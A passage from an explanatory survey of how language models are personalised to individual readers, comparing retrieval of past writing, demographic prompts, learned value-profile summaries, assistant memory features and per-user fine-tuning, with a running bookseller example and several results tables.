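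Nobody had labelled which parts of a person's history matter for this, so Park and colleagues estimated how useful each record was. They split each author's records at random into groups of five and had a model write short profiles of the author from each group. A second model then used each profile to predict the author's reactions. They used three random splits and three profiles per group, so each record contributed to nine profiles. A record's usefulness is the average F1 of the predictions made with those profiles. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses deltas and when it predicts deltas that were never given.

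Using the post itself as the query finds records on the same topic. Park and colleagues instead trained a model to write better queries. The model first writes a question about something the post leaves out. For a post on healthcare policy, one such question is "What are the user's core values regarding government intervention in individual choice?" It then ties the question to the post by writing a query about whether this author puts individual autonomy above collective benefit in access to healthcare. For each training post, the model wrote 16 candidate queries, and training taught it to favour those that found more useful records. For Ana, such a query might be "Does she blame people who leave their families?", which is much more likely than the post itself to find the thriller review.

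With the same trained profile writer each time, the methods of choosing records gave these F1 scores for three prediction models:

| How the system chose records | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.386 | 0.430 | 0.248 |
| Most recent | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.253 |
| Word overlap with the post | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.275 |
| Embedding similarity to the post | 0.355 | 0.445 | 0.244 |
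| Learned query | 0.400 | 0.466 | 0.279 |

Searching by topic worked poorly. With the smallest model, both kinds of topic search did worse than picking records at random. Retraining the search model while keeping the post as the query hardly helped, which suggests that the post doesn't contain the information needed to find useful records.

The case for the learned queries is weaker. They came first in every column, but they beat the most recent records by only 0.005 to 0.025, on a test set of 168 posts by 69 people. Park and colleagues also scored the searches directly, on a scale where 1 means the five most useful records in the best order. The learned queries scored 0.621, using the post as the query scored 0.618, and random selection scored 0.608. Better ranking on this measure therefore can't explain most of the learned queries' advantage over the post.

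The whole system raised the 70B model's F1 from 0.328 without any history to 0.466, but part of this gain probably comes from how readily the model answers "yes". The chance that the model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, which doesn't depend on how readily it answers "yes", rose only from 65% to 68%, and for GPT-4o mini it fell slightly. With GPT-5 making the predictions, the profiles raised F1 from 0.372 to just 0.379, although Park and colleagues had trained the system for GPT-4o mini and expect retraining to widen the gap.

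It's also unclear how useful records differ from useless ones. Park and colleagues report in one analysis that the least useful records were more likely than the most useful ones to share the post's topic, but the opposite in another. The five most useful records also differed across the three prediction models, with only about a quarter overlapping between any two. Some of that difference may be noise, because each record's score depends on the four others in its group.

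Topic search did better on another task, predicting people's answers to survey questions from their answers to other questions. Accuracy was 43% with records chosen at random, 49% with records chosen by word overlap and 53% with records chosen by learned queries. A person's answer about one tax is direct evidence of their view on another. A bookseller who had asked Ana directly about family and independence could therefore rely more on topic search than one who had only her reviews.

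### Training the search on usefulness

Salemi and colleagues had already tried to replace similarity with usefulness in 2024. They ran the language model with one record at a time in the prompt and scored each output against the text the person had really written. Those scores set a target probability for each record:

$$p(d \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{score of the output with } d\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\text{score of the output with } d'\big)}$$

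They then trained the search model to match these targets. Accuracy on the citation task rose from 63.6% to 66.8%, but ROUGE-1 rose only from 18.3 to 18.7 on headlines and fell slightly on scholarly titles. No search method was best everywhere. For 8.5% to 18.4% of inputs, depending on the task, using no history gave the best result or tied for it.

This kind of training needs a target text written by the person. If a bookseller trained a search model this way on customers' reviews, the search model would learn to find records that help a language model write like Ana, but the bookseller needs text written for her. The target would have to be her reactions to descriptions, much as Park and colleagues used deltas.

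A record can also help a model without revealing anything about the reader. For example, three headlines by any journalist show it what a headline looks like. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by swapping a person's records for similar ones from other people. Compared with no history, the person's own records made each token (a word or piece of a word) of the text they had really written about 4% more probable, and other people's records made it about 2.4% more probable. So more than half of the benefit did not depend on whose records they were. Any study that compares demonstrations only with an empty prompt will count that part as personalisation. For Ana, a similar swap would show whether the model had picked up her attachment to tradition or just how to write about family sagas.

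### How many examples, and in what order

More examples don't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues inserted a fixed number of records, quality was highest with five. With ten, quality was slightly lower, and the history made the result worse than using no history in 32% of cases, up from 23% with five. Later records may repeat or contradict earlier ones. In Yuan and colleagues' film example, one useful record shows that the person likes comedies, and another shows that they once needed something for young children. Together, these records could lead the model to suggest a children's comedy for an adult's evening alone.

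The value of a record therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, and the order may matter too. There are $8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 = 1{,}680$ ways to choose and order four of Ana's eight reviews, and more than 1.5 billion if she has 200. Yuan and colleagues train a model to score the records in light of one another, and reward it when the chosen sequence makes the person's real text more probable. Liu and colleagues' method adds one record at a time and can stop at any point, including before the first. In their tests it scored higher than Yuan and colleagues' method while using 44% less history, and both beat plain similarity search. These results don't separate the effect of order from that of choosing better records.

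Selecting examples still seems to matter even when a model can read a very long prompt. Park and colleagues gave the 70B model an author's most recent records directly, without a profile. F1 was 0.370 with ten records and 0.261 with 500, compared with 0.328 with no records. *APeB* (2026), a test of personalised shopping assistants, likewise found that adding more of a person's history brought little benefit, although their own history worked better than a shuffled one.

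Keeping the most recent records works surprisingly well. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) compared this with choosing past purchases by category or by embedding similarity, and neither alternative beat it consistently. Recent records may reflect current tastes better, but that advantage should matter less for values, which are supposed to last. If Ana wrote the thriller review four years ago, it is probably still good evidence of how she sees a son's duty.

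### Copying the surface

The model has no built-in way to separate the features of an example that it should copy from those it should ignore. Ana's reviews are short, blunt and full of opinions, and a prompt with an instruction to follow the given patterns may lead it to copy all three traits. That would suit LaMP's writing tasks, but not a description for Ana to read.

In one test, Liu and colleagues shuffled what people had written so that, for instance, a headline no longer belonged to its article. The mismatched examples could still show length, tone and format, but not how the person responds to a particular kind of story. They provided a bit under half of the usual benefit, which gives a sense of how much these surface features contribute.

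A bookseller could label the examples as evidence of what the reader cares about and tell the model not to imitate their style. The bookseller could also use examples of the right kind of text, such as descriptions that Ana chose over others, so copying their style would do less harm.

### Readers with little history

Selection matters less for someone like Ana, because the bookseller can include all eight of her reviews, the thriller among them. But eight reviews may not show much. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared scores for people with different amounts of history. On the tweet task, ROUGE-L was 0.410 for people with fewer than ten earlier tweets and 0.446 for those with 50 to 99. Long answers to questions showed no clear trend, and on headlines the journalists with 100 or more earlier articles scored lowest. These are different people with different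 writing habits, so the comparison can't show what more history would do for any one of them. The prompts in these tasks also held only three to six retrieved records, however long the full history was.

If there is room for only one record, it's worth choosing carefully. In *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models*, similarity search helped most with a single past purchase, though the gain was only about one point.

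The users in LongLaMP's "new user" setting don't appear in the training data, but they still have an average of 34 reviews or 120 papers each, so the setting doesn't test readers with little history. For a customer who has written nothing, a bookseller could use other people's records as examples. Liu and colleagues' swaps suggest that this might provide much of the general benefit of having examples, but the examples would reflect other people's values rather than the customer's.

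## Describing the reader in the prompt: demographics and summaries

A customer who has written nothing may still have given the bookseller an age, a gender and a delivery address. Demographic prompting puts such facts in the prompt before the task. For Ana, the prompt might begin "The reader is a 29-year-old woman living in Portugal", then give the neutral description of Clara's story and an instruction to rewrite it for this reader. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) calls prompting the most common way to give a model demographic information.

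If Ana has written reviews, a model can turn them into a short description of her, which the bookseller can put in the prompt instead of her demographics. Both methods describe the reader in ordinary language and don't change the model's weights. But demographic facts are about groups Ana belongs to, while a summary is supposed to be about Ana herself.

### What age and country reveal

A model's training text links facts such as age and country to opinions and tastes, so including a reader's age and country in the prompt makes continuations that fit those links more probable. If the model associates women in their twenties with independence, it will tend to open with Clara's departure, which seems to be the wrong version for Ana, judging from her reviews.

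Demographic facts can make a model's predictions more accurate on average but less accurate for Ana. Suppose she rates the importance of tradition at 5, while three other readers of her age and country rate it at 2, 2 and 3. Without any information about the four readers, the model predicts 4 for each of them, and its average error is 1.5 points. Given their age and country, it predicts 2 for each of them, and the average error falls to 1 point, but the error for Ana rises from 1 point to 3.

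Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked for this effect in seven models. They had each model answer 55 World Values Survey questions in the place of each of 1,000 people who had taken the survey. Each model answered once with no information about the person and once with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. These facts raised the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. The two models that had done worst without them gained the most. For GPT-5.1, the newest of the seven, the correlation rose only from 0.584 to 0.613.

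The researchers then checked how often each model's answers were closer to the centre of a person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. They estimated that another member of the group would be closer about half the time. The five models that had improved were closer for between 55% and 83% of people. One of the other two was closer for 69%, even though the demographic facts had made it less accurate.

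Some of what Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping is unavoidable. Anyone who knows only a person's group will do best on average by guessing near the group's centre, and a model that always guessed the exact centre would score 100% on this measure. A high score therefore partly reflects how little demographic facts reveal about an individual. Whatever the cause, guesses near the centre are less accurate for unusual members of the group.

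The rate fell when a conversation replaced the list of facts, from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1. In most of these conversations, GPT-5 had played the person, working from the same demographic profile. GPT-5.1's answers became less typical of the group but no more like the individual's. Their correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.539 with conversations about careers, which is lower than with no information.

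### From a history to a summary

A user summary takes two calls to a model. In the first, the model receives the reader's history $h$ and writes a description $z$. In the second, the same model or another one receives the description and the source text $s$, and writes the version for the reader:

$$z \sim q(z \mid h), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(y \mid z, s)$$

The bookseller can store $z$ and reuse it for every book. The second call doesn't include the reviews, so anything the description leaves out is lost, and the model will treat anything the description gets wrong as a fact about Ana.

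A good summary of her eight reviews might be:

> Ana praises books in which people meet their family obligations and keep up inherited customs. She condemned a thriller because a son abandoned his father. The evidence is eight short reviews, which do not show how she feels about independence or ambition.

And a bad one:

> Ana is a traditional Portuguese woman who loves family, faith and home cooking. She dislikes change and prefers short, simple texts.

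Ana has never mentioned faith, and the model probably inferred it from its associations with Portugal. "Dislikes change" turns her fondness for customs into a hostility to change she has never expressed. The last claim confuses how she writes with what she likes to read. The bad summary would still lead to the harvest version of Clara's story, so the bookseller might not notice the errors until the next book. There, the model plays up a village priest for a reader who has no interest in him.

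A summary can also be accurate but too general to be useful. "Ana enjoys well-written stories with strong characters" is true of nearly everyone who buys novels, so it can't help a model choose between the harvest and departure versions.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

The big commercial assistants already work from stored descriptions of their users. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, kept a list of details, mostly ones that people had asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, in which a background process goes through many past chats and writes up what may be useful as starting context for new ones. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT plans it around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and a hotel with strong air conditioning, all of which came up in earlier chats. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade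 to ChatGPT memory* reports that OpenAI's internal score for following people's preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

Claude used to write one summary of a person's chats and update it every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during the chat. By default it doesn't store anything about health, religious beliefs, politics or similar subjects, but people can allow it to. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that even then, Claude doesn't store some things, such as criminal history and immigration status.

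That default is sensible for privacy, but many people state their values most openly when they discuss religion and politics. If Ana's love of family customs had a religious basis, Claude's memory would normally keep the customs and leave out the reason. Both companies describe memory mainly as a store of facts, projects and preferences, so neither system is really a value profile, though either may record some values.

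### Comparing examples, summaries and demographics

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how well each of the three kinds of evidence lets a model predict a person's ratings.

The researchers used two language models in sequence. The first, the encoder, receives some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, a description of the values that would explain those ratings. The second, the decoder, receives the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose. They trained the decoder (Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model) but not the encoder. Training the encoder too might have produced profiles that helped the decoder but made no sense to a human reader.

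For comparison, they trained other decoders that received the person's past ratings themselves, the person's demographic details, or nothing about the person. Half of the people supplied the training data and the other half the test, and the researchers repeated this with five random splits. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | What the ratings are about | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinions in the United States | 10,000 | 731,000 |
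| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions in the United Kingdom | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |

The last two are small and gave noisy results, so the main findings come from the first four. ValuePrism is also unusual because each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty, with the judgements that follow from it, rather than a person.

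To compare the kinds of evidence, Sorensen and colleagues measured usable information. A decoder's loss on a rating is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the rating the person really chose. Lower is better. If $L(R)$ is the average loss on new people when the decoder receives evidence $R$, and $L(\varnothing)$ is the loss when it receives none, then the usable information in $R$ is

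$$I(R) = L(\varnothing) - L(R)$$

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with a person's past ratings and 0.85 with a profile written from those ratings. The ratings contain 0.20 of usable information and the profile 0.15, so the profile has kept

$$\frac{1.00 - 0.85}{1.00 - 0.80} = \frac{0.15}{0.20} = 75\%$$

These differences are smaller than they may look. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right answer, a loss of 0.85 to 43%, and a loss of 0.80 to 45%.

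In the real data, past ratings generally contained the most usable information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings in all four large datasets. Encoder quality mattered, since profiles written by two smaller models gave no significant improvement on DICES.

Demographic details generally gave no statistically significant gain, even when the decoder received all of them. The exception was OpinionQA, where they beat the value profiles. OpinionQA is a survey of political opinions, and its demographic details include political affiliation. People choose their political affiliation partly because of their values, so it is arguably more like a short value profile than like age or birthplace.

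The researchers also tried giving people one of a few shared profiles. On OpinionQA and DICES, eight shared profiles worked about as well as a separate one for each person. On OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method had used no demographic data. On DICES, the groups cut across every demographic category. In these two datasets, therefore, much of the information in a personal profile was about which of a few groups the person belonged to. For hate speech, shared profiles kept much less of the information in personal profiles.

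A bookseller should be careful about applying these results to Ana. The decoder only predicts ratings, so the study can't show whether a profile would improve the description of Clara's story. The raters had also supplied far more evidence than Ana has. In the three large datasets with real people, the average ranged from about 40 to 400 ratings per person, and the encoder received about half of them.

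*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a different ranking. When models simulated survey answers, descriptions of values again led to smaller errors than demographic descriptions, but they also did much better than past survey answers given as examples. Although a summary can't contain more information about a person than the answers behind it, it can be easier for a model to use. Sorensen and colleagues had trained a decoder specifically to work from raw ratings. A model without that training may predict better from "puts family duty above ambition" than from twenty answers that imply it. This could plausibly explain the difference, but nobody has tested it by running both studies' methods on the same data.

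Once a description of someone's values is in the prompt, demographic facts seem to add little. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), removing them from written accounts of people's values lowered average accuracy across 12 countries from 90.78% to 90.54%. But Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions by combining a value profile with demographics, so these facts may still be worth including when they are already available.

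### Does the ranking hold for generated text?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared demographics and value profiles on a task closer to the bookseller's. They started with 959 American adults who had filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire and picked 152 whose values differed as much as possible. Models then wrote advice for these people about situations in which two values conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's own scores:

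| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| All 19 values, with their importance to the person | 0.292 | 0.214 |
| Only the values that matter for this request | 0.372 | 0.354 |

Demographic facts had almost no effect here, even though they included political affiliation.

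The method in the last row chooses values by multiplying each value's importance to the person, compared with their other values, by its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). Ana's tradition score is +1.1, and suppose she scores +0.8 for care for those close to her, +0.9 for security and −0.4 for independence. Clara's story clearly involves tradition, care and independence, but not security. The products are 1.1 for tradition, 0.8 for care, 0 for security and −0.4 for independence. The prompt would name tradition and care as the values to emphasise, and independence as relevant but unimportant to this reader. It would leave out security, although Ana scores higher on security than on care.

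Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people rate advice written with and without the selected values, and the results suggest that the effect is hard to notice. On a six-point scale, the average rating for how strongly the advice expressed those values rose from 4.44 without them to 4.62 with them. The researchers deliberately did not ask the people who supplied the 152 profiles which advice they would rather receive. People asked whether a text reflects their values may respond to its other qualities, but a bookseller mainly needs to know which text the reader prefers.

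The methods also worked less well for people who put achievement, power or wealth first than for those who put caring and tolerance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models already tend to give caring, cautious advice, so their output needs to change less to suit a profile that agrees with this.

### Training a model to write useful summaries

An instruction to summarise a reader does not specify which details will matter later. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, found that summaries produced this way were often too generic or too focused on one aspect of a person. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, found the same problem in an artificial test where half of the users wanted to read about cats and half about dogs. One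 summary from an untrained summariser described a person who liked "affectionate and playful qualities in pets", and another recorded a taste for short, factual information. Neither mentioned cats or dogs, although that preference was the only relevant detail in the test.

The solution in both studies is to judge a summary by the predictions it makes possible. Suppose Ana has chosen the harvest version over the departure version. In PLUS, the system that Nam and colleagues built, a summariser writes a summary $z$ of her earlier history. A reward model, which scores how much a person would like a text, then scores both versions using the summary. The summariser's reward is

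$$\log \sigma\big(r(\text{harvest} \mid z) - r(\text{departure} \mid z)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With "enjoys well-written stories", the two versions might score the same. The probability of Ana's real choice is then 50% and the reward −0.69. A summary that mentions family obligations might put the harvest version 1.5 points ahead, which gives a probability of 82% and a reward of −0.20. Over many readers and choices, training makes the more rewarding kinds of summary more likely. The reward model trains in alternation with the summariser, so it also gets better at using the summaries.

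*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate reward model. Its summariser receives a higher reward when its summary makes the writing model more likely to produce the text the person chose and less likely to produce the one they rejected. AlignXplore+ (Liu, Guan and colleagues) bases its reward on the probability that another language model assigns to the person's actual choice. It also rewards summaries that are still useful after an update with newer history.

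| System | Predicting choices | Generated text | Judge of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUS | 62.9% correct for real people in PRISM, against 59.8% without personalisation | GPT-4o with a summary beat GPT-4o without one 72% of the time | A reward model trained on people's stated preferences |
| POPI | 71.5% on science explanations with a 52-token summary, against 56.1% with 3,175 tokens of raw examples | Beat the plain model 63.8% of the time, against 49.3% with raw examples | GPT-4o, with a description of the reader |
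| AlignXplore+ | 75.1% on average over nine tests, against 72.1% for summaries from the same model before training | 62.4% on the one test that involves writing, against 60.1% before training | The test's own automatic scoring |

No person judged the generated text in these results, and experiments in which people judge text fitted to themselves are a much stricter test. On real people's choices, PLUS gained only three percentage points. Its 72% win rate is more impressive, but the published summaries include phrases such as "prefers detailed, balanced responses", which would describe plenty of people. Giving GPT-4o another person's summary would show how much of the 72% comes from personalisation.

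Training the summariser seems to matter more than using a bigger one. In a test with artificial users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, the reward model's predictions were 59.9% correct with summaries from an untrained 3-billion-parameter model, and about the same with summaries from GPT-4o. Training the small summariser raised accuracy to 69.4%, which matched the result of telling the reward model what each user cared about.

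Summaries also help when the subject changes. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on people who liked cats or dogs, then tested it on people who liked birds or rabbits. Accuracy was 94% with summaries and 73% with the raw examples in the prompt. This is encouraging for Ana, whose most revealing review is of a thriller. But Liu, Guan and colleagues found that how well summaries transfer depends on the history they describe. Summaries of what people had written and chosen in forum discussions predicted their news reading with 75% accuracy, but summaries of their news reading predicted their choices in discussions with only 51% accuracy, which is about chance.

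Raw histories work better than summaries when the model can make good use of them. On a test of film preferences, the same model was right 89% of the time with people's full histories and 76% with AlignXplore+ summaries, perhaps because a summary drops the individual titles. Chen and colleagues found that on AlignX, a large collection of forum discussions, a writing model trained on raw histories predicted choices slightly better than one trained on summaries (74.6% against 71.1%), though its prompts were nine times as long. Stronger models may also need summaries less. On the science explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 beat its own unpersonalised answers 72% of the time with raw examples and 70% with summaries. In role-playing conversations, it did worse with either than with no personalisation.

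The science explanations are also an easy case for a short summary, because each artificial reader had one of five levels of education, and 52 tokens are more than enough to convey that. Describing a reader's values and how she ranks them would take more tokens.

### When a preference reverses

Using a single summary assumes that the reader wants much the same thing each time. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives examples of people whose preferences change between requests. One person who wanted to cook lasagne chose a response with a list of ingredients and numbered steps, but later, when asking for last-minute study tips, rejected a numbered list in favour of flowing advice. The summary "prefers structured answers" would correctly predict the first choice but not the second.

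This example is weaker than it looks, because the rejected answer about lasagne contained only the remark that there are many great recipes and that it depends on personal preference. Anyone who wanted to cook would have picked the answer with the recipe. The preference that reversed was also about style, and a person can want numbered steps for one task and not for another while their values stay the same. However, a value can also be relevant to one text and not to another. Ana might want a description of a saga to begin with family duty but have no use for it in a description of a travel guide, where a model that has it in the prompt may mention it anyway.

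EXACT deals with reversals by storing a separate description for each past request. It has a library of 42 attributes, such as "concise", "empathetic" and "principled". For each choice the person has made, it finds the three attributes that most help the model favour the chosen text over the rejected one. For a new request, it looks up the most similar past request and adds that request's three attributes to the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method predicted 66.6% of choices in PRISM correctly, against 57.2% when the prompt held the person's whole available history. Using one fixed set of attributes per person did worse than looking them up each time.

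Yu and colleagues sampled three groups of only ten people each, with about 20 choices per person, and kept a fifth of the choices for the test. That is around 40 predictions per group, so the nine-point lead amounts to about four predictions in each group. Gemini 3 Flash judged the generated text.

Other results suggest that fitting the description to the request helps a little. When Chen and colleagues let POPI write a new summary for each request, its average win rate across eight models rose from 70.8% to 72.1%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh saw a clearer benefit from selecting values for each request. Their approach also seems to suit Ana better than EXACT's, because it keeps one account of her values and selects the ones relevant to each book. A search for the most similar old request would probably find the farm novel and miss the thriller again.

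### Reading and correcting a summary

Even a careful summariser has to guess at a reader's values. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several values could explain the same ratings, and that the summariser may pick one arbitrarily. If it takes Ana's praise for the brothers as a sign that she values tradition, every later description will follow from that guess.

Ana can read a summary, which she couldn't do with a list of numbers or an adapter's weights. She could delete "faith" and add that she left home at eighteen and likes family sagas because she misses it. Such an edit is only useful if the model responds to it sensibly, and Sorensen and colleagues have some evidence on this. They gave Gemini two value profiles and two sets of predicted ratings, and asked it to match them. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. When the question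 was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% with one that put the collective good first.

ChatGPT users can correct details on their memory summary page, and Claude users can edit or delete each stored topic. Removing a detail completely takes more work. OpenAI advises people to delete it wherever it appears in the memory summary, saved memories, past chats, stored files and connected apps. Deleting a Claude conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it, so users must remove those separately.

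The reader also has to recognise a mistake, which can be hard. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues began to doubt his own answer after reading a model's mistaken explanation of his values. A summary that cites its evidence would make mistakes easier to recognise. Ana can quickly check "condemned a thriller because a son abandoned his father" against her own review, but "dislikes change" may leave her wondering whether it's true.

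## Fine-tuning on the reader's own writing

A summary takes up room in every prompt, and a model has to select what goes in it. Instead of using a summary, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on texts that Ana wrote.

### How reviews become training data

Each training example pairs an input with a target text. In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) used a journalist's articles as inputs and the headlines as targets. They split each tweet in two, because tweets have no separate input, and trained the model to write the second part from the first. For Ana, the input could be a neutral description of a book and her star rating, and the target would be her review.

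The model learns to predict the target one token at a time. If $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the target, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose one of Ana's reviews says that the brothers "kept their word to their father". From the preceding text, the model at first gives "father" a probability of 5%, which adds 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 40%, the word adds only 0.9. Training makes this kind of adjustment for every token of every review.

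### One adapter per reader, or one model for everyone

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, proposed OPPU, which gives each person their own adapter, trained on their whole history. The bookseller would load Ana's adapter whenever the model wrote something for her. The alternative is to train one shared model on everybody's texts and put each person's history $h_u$ in the prompt. Writing $\Delta$ for the added weights and $D_u$ for the training pairs of person $u$, the two approaches minimise

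$$\text{own adapter:}\quad \sum_{(x,y)\in D_u} L(\theta + \Delta_u;\; x,\; y)$$

$$\text{shared model:}\quad \sum_{u}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_u} L(\theta + \Delta;\; (h_u, x),\; y)$$

Ana's adapter would have eight reviews to learn from. A shared model can learn from thousands of customers how a person's earlier texts relate to their next one, then apply that to the reviews in Ana's prompt. It also works for a new customer without further training. But Salemi and Zamani warn that a model trained on many people's data could reveal one person's private information to another, so they tested only separate adapters.

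Separate adapters need far fewer resources than separate models, but the total is still considerable. Salemi and Zamani report that a full copy of FlanT5-XXL takes 45 GB and a small adapter for it takes 55 MB, so a million customers would need 45,000 TB for full copies or 55 TB for adapters. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18 MB of storage and 140 seconds of training per person with Llama 3 8B. At that rate, training a million adapters one after another would take about 39,000 hours.

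The bookseller would also have to repeat the training. Retrieval can use Ana's thriller review as soon as she posts it, but her adapter won't reflect it until the next training run. If the bookseller switches to a newer model, every adapter becomes useless, because each is a correction to one particular set of weights. Adapters do keep prompts short and remove the need to search her history. Tan, Zeng and colleagues also point out that an adapter learns from a reader's entire history, even though people's interests change and can conflict.

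Some intermediate methods need fewer resources than a separate adapter for each person. *Personalized Pieces*, by Tan, Liu and Jiang, lets people share parts of their adapters and assemble new ones from them. *CARD*, by Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), trains one adapter for each group of people with similar histories, then adds only 128 numbers for each individual.

### What Ana's reviews teach the model

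Her review of the thriller reads: "Great chases. But the son runs off and leaves his old father to the gang. Unforgivable." The last word is the most revealing. If each word and full stop is one token, "Unforgivable" is one of 19 tokens, and the loss gives it the same weight as each full stop, so the three full stops together count for more than it does.

The model mostly learns how Ana writes reviews. If the bookseller asks it to describe Clara's story, it may well produce a few blunt fragments and a verdict. Some of Ana's values will also show, since words and phrases like "father" and "kept their word" become more probable. But she used them to review books she had already read, not to show how a description should tempt her to read one.

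The thriller review causes a further problem. It is a target like the others, so training on it makes the model more likely to write about a son who abandons his father, even though Ana clearly objects to this. The loss measures how well the model reproduces her text, regardless of whether she is condemning or praising what she describes.

Better targets would only partly help. Suppose the bookseller knew that the harvest version was right for Ana and used it as a target. Training would make that version more probable, but the loss would not identify the departure version as the one to avoid. The two versions share most of their words, so the departure version could easily become more probable too. The model might learn to write plainly about farms, fathers and engineering without learning that the order mattered. To learn that, it needs a second text to compare with the first, which preference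 alignment provides.

Song and colleagues try to create the comparison from a person's writing alone. For each text the person wrote, the group's model writes its own version from the same prompt. The system then adjusts the person's 128 numbers to favour the real text over the model's version. Because the prompt is the same, the two texts should differ more in style than in subject. For Ana, the comparison would be between her blunt review and a more typical one. But she didn't reject the typical review by writing a different one, and she might have enjoyed reading it.

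### Retrieval against personal adapters on LaMP

Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with personal adapters on all seven LaMP tasks, using FlanT5-XXL. Retrieval put four records in the prompt, while each adapter trained on the person's history for 50 passes. In their June 2025 revision, which repeats the averages of the first version, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92% and the adapters by 1.07%. Using both gave 15.98%. These are the best results for each method, with ROUGE-1 multiplied by 100:

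| Task | Neither | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, % correct | 50.2 | 50.6 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Movie tag, % correct | 35.9 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Rating, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Headline, ROUGE-1 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Scholarly title, ROUGE-1 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Email subject, ROUGE-1 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
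| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The comparison was a little unfair to the adapters on the citation task, where they were trained to write abstracts from titles but tested on picking which of two papers the person had cited. It isn't obvious why that training would help. But for movie tags, headlines and scholarly titles, the training and test tasks were the same, and the adapters still brought almost no improvement.

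Salemi and Zamani attribute the adapters' weak results to a shortage of data per person. In five of the seven tasks, an adapter was more likely to help people with longer histories. Retrieval was less likely to help them overall, perhaps because searching more records creates more chances for error. The analysis is crude because it counts each person as +1 if the method helped and −1 if it hurt, and leaves out everyone whose score stayed the same, so it doesn't measure the size of the benefit. The journalists had an average of 205 earlier articles each, but their adapters raised the headline score by only 0.2 points. If 205 articles are too little data, very few booksellers' customers will ever have enough.

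A long history can also include other people's writing. Longer histories didn't help the adapters write scholarly titles, and in 17 of the 18 cases where performance dropped, the researcher was not the main author of most of the papers in the history. A bookseller would have the same problem with an account shared by a family.

Sharing most of the training between people seems to reduce how much history each one needs. With five records per person, CARD reached a ROUGE-1 of about 0.216 on headlines, against 0.146 for the unpersonalised model. Its scores peaked at around ten records, and on tweets they fell when histories became long. CARD is therefore a more plausible option than a personal adapter for someone with eight reviews, at least if the aim is to imitate her writing.

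### Three newer comparisons that disagree

Tan, Zeng and colleagues reported that OPPU, combined with retrieval and written profiles, beat prompt-only methods on all seven LaMP tasks. Later studies have compared OPPU with retrieval using newer models, including those by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, by Song and colleagues, and by Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores multiplied by 100. "SFT" means fine-tuning without a separate adapter for each person, and "random" means examples picked at random from the person's history.

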